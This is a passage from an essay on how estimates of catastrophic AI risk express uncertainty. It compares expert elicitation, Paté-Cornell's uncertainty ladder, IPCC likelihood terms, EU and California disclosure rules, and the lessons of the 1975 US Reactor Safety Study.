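No row shows both a probability and a confidence rating for every step. Barrett, Fox and colleagues come closest to rating confidence at every step, but their figures are targets for a safety argument, not estimates of how likely a disaster is. Most authors say where their numbers came from, but they seldom rate how good that source is for each step, and their explanations are in the surrounding text, which is left out when the number is quoted elsewhere.

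Murray's design shows the value of explaining what an estimate is based on. Cybersecurity experts looked at increasingly difficult tasks that a language model could solve, then estimated how likely attackers with such a model would be to complete one step of an attack. Readers can distinguish the model's measured score from the experts' judgment about the real-world probability it implies.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling* also reports how its experts behaved. The researchers checked whether people who disagreed with the group gave wider ranges, as they should if they know they are outliers. One expert apparently overlooked a factor's baseline and gave a figure three times lower. Another gave the same estimate for every test task linked to a factor, although harder tasks generally led to higher estimates of how much AI would help attackers. Readers can judge the quality of an estimate better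 from such details than from the label "expert elicitation".

The formula from Wisakanto and colleagues is a premise chain much like Carlsmith's:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | it exists) × P(harm | misuse).

Assessors give the likelihood as a band of odds rather than an exact figure because there is little historical data on new or rare events. This avoids false precision, but the band is just as wide for a well-supported estimate as for a guess. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), assessors using the framework are also meant to document their assumptions and uncertainties, so they could record there how well supported each estimate is.

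The sample probably makes the field's practice look better than it is, since several of its authors specialise in risk assessment. Jackson and colleagues say that work on catastrophic AI risk usually expresses uncertainty only implicitly, by discussing it in prose or exploring several scenarios. Touzet and colleagues urge analysts to report confidence levels explicitly, which suggests that this is not common practice.

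### A ladder of uncertainty treatments

Touzet and colleagues recommend a ladder that the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell published in 1996. Each level gives a decision-maker more information about uncertainty than the one below:

| Level | What the analyst provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | The hazard |
| 1 | The worst case |
| 2 | A plausible upper limit on the damage |
| 3 | A single best estimate |
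| 4 | One curve giving the probability of at least each amount of damage |
| 5 | Several such curves, whose spread shows how much confidence to have in the average |

Carlsmith's 5% is at level 3. A level 4 curve would add the chances of smaller and larger disasters, but it would mix randomness with ignorance. Suppose a cooling system fails at random in 10% of data centres each year, or suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that a design flaw will make every such system fail this year. The curve for a single data centre is the same in both cases, but a company with 50 data centres has a realistic chance of losing all of them at once only in the second.

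At level 5 the company would see separate curves with and without the flaw. Touzet and colleagues want analysts to aim for the higher levels when the stakes are high.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament came close to level 5. Participants estimated the probability of two sizes of disaster, so each group's medians give two points on a curve. For 2100, the AI experts' medians are six to eight times as high as the superforecasters', which is a clear reason not to rely on either group's curve.

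If the curves had been close together, that would have been less informative than the ladder suggests. At Level 5, agreement between sources counts as confidence, but experts can agree without much evidence. No level shows whether a curve came from measurements or opinions.

### Borrowing only the likelihood words

In 2024, one author proposed that AI safety researchers adopt the IPCC's likelihood terms, especially when writing for the public. The author argues that climate scientists have used these terms for decades in a similarly heated debate, but accepts that giving the numbers is usually better. One weakness, the author says, is that AI researchers sometimes need terms for probabilities below 1% or above 99%.

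The proposal cites the IPCC's 2010 guidance, which sets out both scales, but adopts only the one for likelihood. "Likely" and "very likely" express different probabilities, although the author suggested in the later discussion that they express different levels of confidence. The same evidence can support "likely" better because "likely" is the weaker claim. But a forecaster who has counted 700 successes in 1,000 trials and one who is guessing at 70% would both have to write "likely".

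Using only the IPCC's likelihood terms could also mislead readers who know the full scheme. Under the IPCC's rules, a likelihood stated alone implies high or very high confidence. An AI researcher who wrote "misaligned systems are likely to cause a major disaster" and linked to the IPCC's definitions would appear to claim strong support for a personal guess. The IPCC also forbids using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. Without that rule, researchers would probably use the phrase that way.

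The words don't help with multiplication either. The toy chain's 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 would become "likely", "about as likely as not" and "very unlikely". Each term covers a range of probabilities, and multiplying the ends of those ranges gives anything from zero to 6.6%. Readers still couldn't tell which of the three numbers came from laboratory trials.

### Why authors leave out the rest

AI risk estimates rarely use these methods partly because there are few rules for making such estimates. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues write that governments have recommended or required risk assessments from AI developers but mostly left the methods undefined, and that there is no consensus on the best methods.

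Some of the evidence is also secret. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's review, and Touzet and colleagues list outsiders' limited access to AI models among the causes of uncertainty. Outsiders can't rate evidence that a company won't release, but secrecy doesn't explain why people who work with public evidence don't rate it, or why companies don't rate their own.

A third reason may be that people assume one general warning covers all their estimates. Carlsmith says that his numbers are his own subjective judgments, but it is an inference that he left out separate confidence ratings for this reason. A general warning doesn't replace separate ratings, because one person can know a lot about how fast AI is improving and very little about how governments would respond to an accident.

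The other explanations are inferences too. Many AI researchers may share the view, standard among decision theorists, that a probability already includes all of someone's doubt. An author with this view will see a separate confidence rating as redundant or confused.

Blank entries probably discourage authors even more. Under the IPCC's rules, four of Carlsmith's six premises would get neither a probability nor a confidence level. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reports that some experts consider a loss of control within several years implausible, others consider it likely, and others still see a modest risk that deserves attention because of its severity. Someone who tried to estimate that risk while applying the IPCC's rules strictly would have no estimate to publish.

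Readers also want a single figure, and one is easy to find. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the answers of AI models with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The researchers' median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, so the figure a journalist reports could triple depending on which average they choose. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%, a range that is much harder to put in a headline. Language models gave a mean of 10.2%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. People who ask several chatbots will therefore see far more agreement than exists among the researchers, although the models have no evidence of their own about whether AI will cause extinction.

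Finally, an author may fear that opponents will use an admission of weak evidence to dismiss the risk. No AI author in the sample gives this reason, but the fear would be reasonable. In the dispute over the origins of COVID-19, a newspaper columnist treated "low confidence" as if it meant no evidence. Companies that want to reassure the public also have a reason to avoid admitting that their evidence is weak, since doing so could delay a product.

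### What the rules for AI developers require

A law requiring everyone to disclose the same things could remove several of these reasons. Developers of general-purpose AI can choose to follow the European Union's Code of Practice to comply with the AI Act. CSET explains that developers who follow it estimate the probability and severity of every systemic risk they identify. According to Validaitor, a company that sells AI compliance services, they can express the result as a risk matrix or a probability distribution. A risk matrix shows the likelihood and severity of each risk, so it can leave out confidence.

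The code sets stricter requirements for forecasts of AI progress. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires developers to estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they already have. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must justify the estimate and state their assumptions and uncertainties. This is close to a traceable account, but it applies to the kind of premise that already has the best evidence.

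The chapter also endorses precaution when scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment. A developer that admits its evidence is weak is therefore not excused from acting, which should make the admission less dangerous for people worried about a risk.

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, as the first law of its kind in the United States. The main duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) apply to developers that make the most advanced models and have revenue above $500 million a year. When these developers release a model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. The provision on these reports doesn't require a probability, a confidence rating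 or an account of what was measured.

Two other provisions could matter more in practice. The first bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that called a risk "very low" while privately considering the evidence poor might break that rule, although the law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. The second lets developers redact trade secrets and security information but requires them to keep the full text for five years. They must also describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, so readers would at least learn that some of the evidence is missing.

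New York was still considering its own law when California acted, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's governor signed one in December 2025.

### The reactor safety study of 1975

Nuclear engineers went through a similar argument in the early 1970s. No commercial reactor had ever melted down, and officials at the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to show that a meltdown was very unlikely. Norman Rasmussen of MIT and Saul Levine, who worked for the commission, led a three-year study that cost $3 million. They used event trees, which follow an accident forward from its first failure, and fault trees, which work backward from a failure to its possible causes. An analyst gives each branch a probability and combines the probabilities, as in a premise chain.

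The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over as regulator, published the final report in October 1975. The NRC's press release put the chance of a reactor accident killing a person living near a plant at one in five billion a year. *The Reactor Safety Study*, an article by the agency's historian, says the report's executive summary presented its low probabilities with an assurance that hid their uncertainty.

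Congressman Morris Udall complained, and the NRC appointed an outside review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* but could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. They were certain, however, that the error bands were too narrow. The data were inadequate, some of the statistics were wrong, and the study had difficulty accounting for failures that share a cause, such as a fire that disables several safety systems at once.

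In the terms used for AI estimates, the group lowered the confidence without changing the likelihood. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* later argued that the study's figures were probably too pessimistic and, at worst, too optimistic by less than a factor of four. This argument concerned the likelihood, which the group had declined to settle.

One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that a meltdown was much less likely than the limit set by experience. Suppose reactors have run for a combined 300 years without a meltdown. That record shows, at the 95% level, only that the chance of a meltdown is below about 1% per reactor per year. If a study calculates a chance of one in a million, the remaining factor of 10,000 comes from the model. AI risk estimates depend on models and judgments in the same way, but have much less data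 on the individual steps.

In January 1979 the NRC's chairman sent Congress a policy statement withdrawing any past endorsement of the executive summary (Hendrie, 1979). The commission also said it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable. It told staff not to compare the overall results with other risks without indicating the wide uncertainty. Anyone who asked for a copy of the study or its summary would also receive the critical review and the policy statement. Sending the documents together was a practical way to keep the qualifications from getting lost, although a journalist could still quote the number alone.

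Two months later, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The study had identified small coolant leaks and operator mistakes as important causes of meltdowns, and both contributed to the accident. Official inquiries called for more risk assessment, and the method regained support. The study's list of possible failures had proved more useful than its overall risk estimate, just as Carlsmith's individual premises proved more useful than his overall estimate in the exchange with the superforecasters.

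Lewis and colleagues also recommended that, where data are inadequate, analysts should state the limits of their knowledge, without pressure to give anything more precise than bounds for what they can't quantify. The IPCC's criterion A is much the same. Touzet and colleagues favor numbers more, partly because analysts can attach confidence levels to them. But the reactor study's error bands were far too narrow, so quantifying uncertainty doesn't guarantee that people will estimate it well.

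### How nuclear guidance changed

It took three decades for the regulator to issue detailed instructions on uncertainty. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, trace the later steps ("PRA" is probabilistic risk assessment, the method of the 1975 study):

| Year | Document | What it says about uncertainty |
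|---|---|---|
| 1995 | NRC policy statement | Encourages risk assessment and calls the treatment of uncertainty an important issue |
| 1999 | NRC white paper | Expects a "risk-informed" approach to identify and quantify sources of uncertainty |
| 2009 | Engineering societies' standard | Requires analysts to address uncertainty, but not in any particular way |
| 2009 | First edition of the NRC's guidance | Explains how to do it and how to use the results in a decision |

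Drouin and colleagues point out that a requirement in an engineering standard is not in itself a legal one. But a company that wants the NRC to accept a risk assessment has a strong reason to comply, because the agency's reviewers check how the company dealt with uncertainty. Nobody has comparable power over the author of an AI estimate. The 2017 edition was still the latest on the NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* page in August 2026. That month the agency asked for comments on its *Draft Interim Staff Guidance* (2026), which would help staff review risk assessments.

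Drouin and colleagues divide the uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge into three types, and all three apply to the toy chain:

- Parameter uncertainty concerns the value of an input, such as whether the 0.8 should be 0.71 or 0.87.
- Model uncertainty concerns how the analyst represents the system, such as the assumptions about cost and adoption behind the 0.5.
- Completeness uncertainty concerns what the analysis leaves out, such as a catastrophe in which no AI system defeats a monitor.

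The recommended treatment depends on the type of uncertainty. Analysts represent uncertain parameters as probability distributions and carry these through the calculation. For modelling assumptions, they test whether a different assumption would change the decision. For something missing from the analysis, they can try to show that even a pessimistic estimate of its effect would be too small to matter. This last step is hard to apply to AI because few people would agree on a pessimistic estimate for a route to catastrophe that nobody has thought of.

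The guidance also tells analysts to check for errors that several inputs share. Suppose a reactor has two pumps of the same design, and the chance that a pump of this design fails when needed is either 1% or 10%, with equal probability. Squaring the average, 5.5%, gives a 0.3% chance that both fail. But the same failure rate applies to both pumps, so the chance that both fail is either 0.01% or 1%, which averages about 0.5%. Treating the two uncertainties as unrelated makes the risk look 40% smaller than it is.

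The essay on "dissolving" AI risk did something similar when it mixed different people's answers at random.
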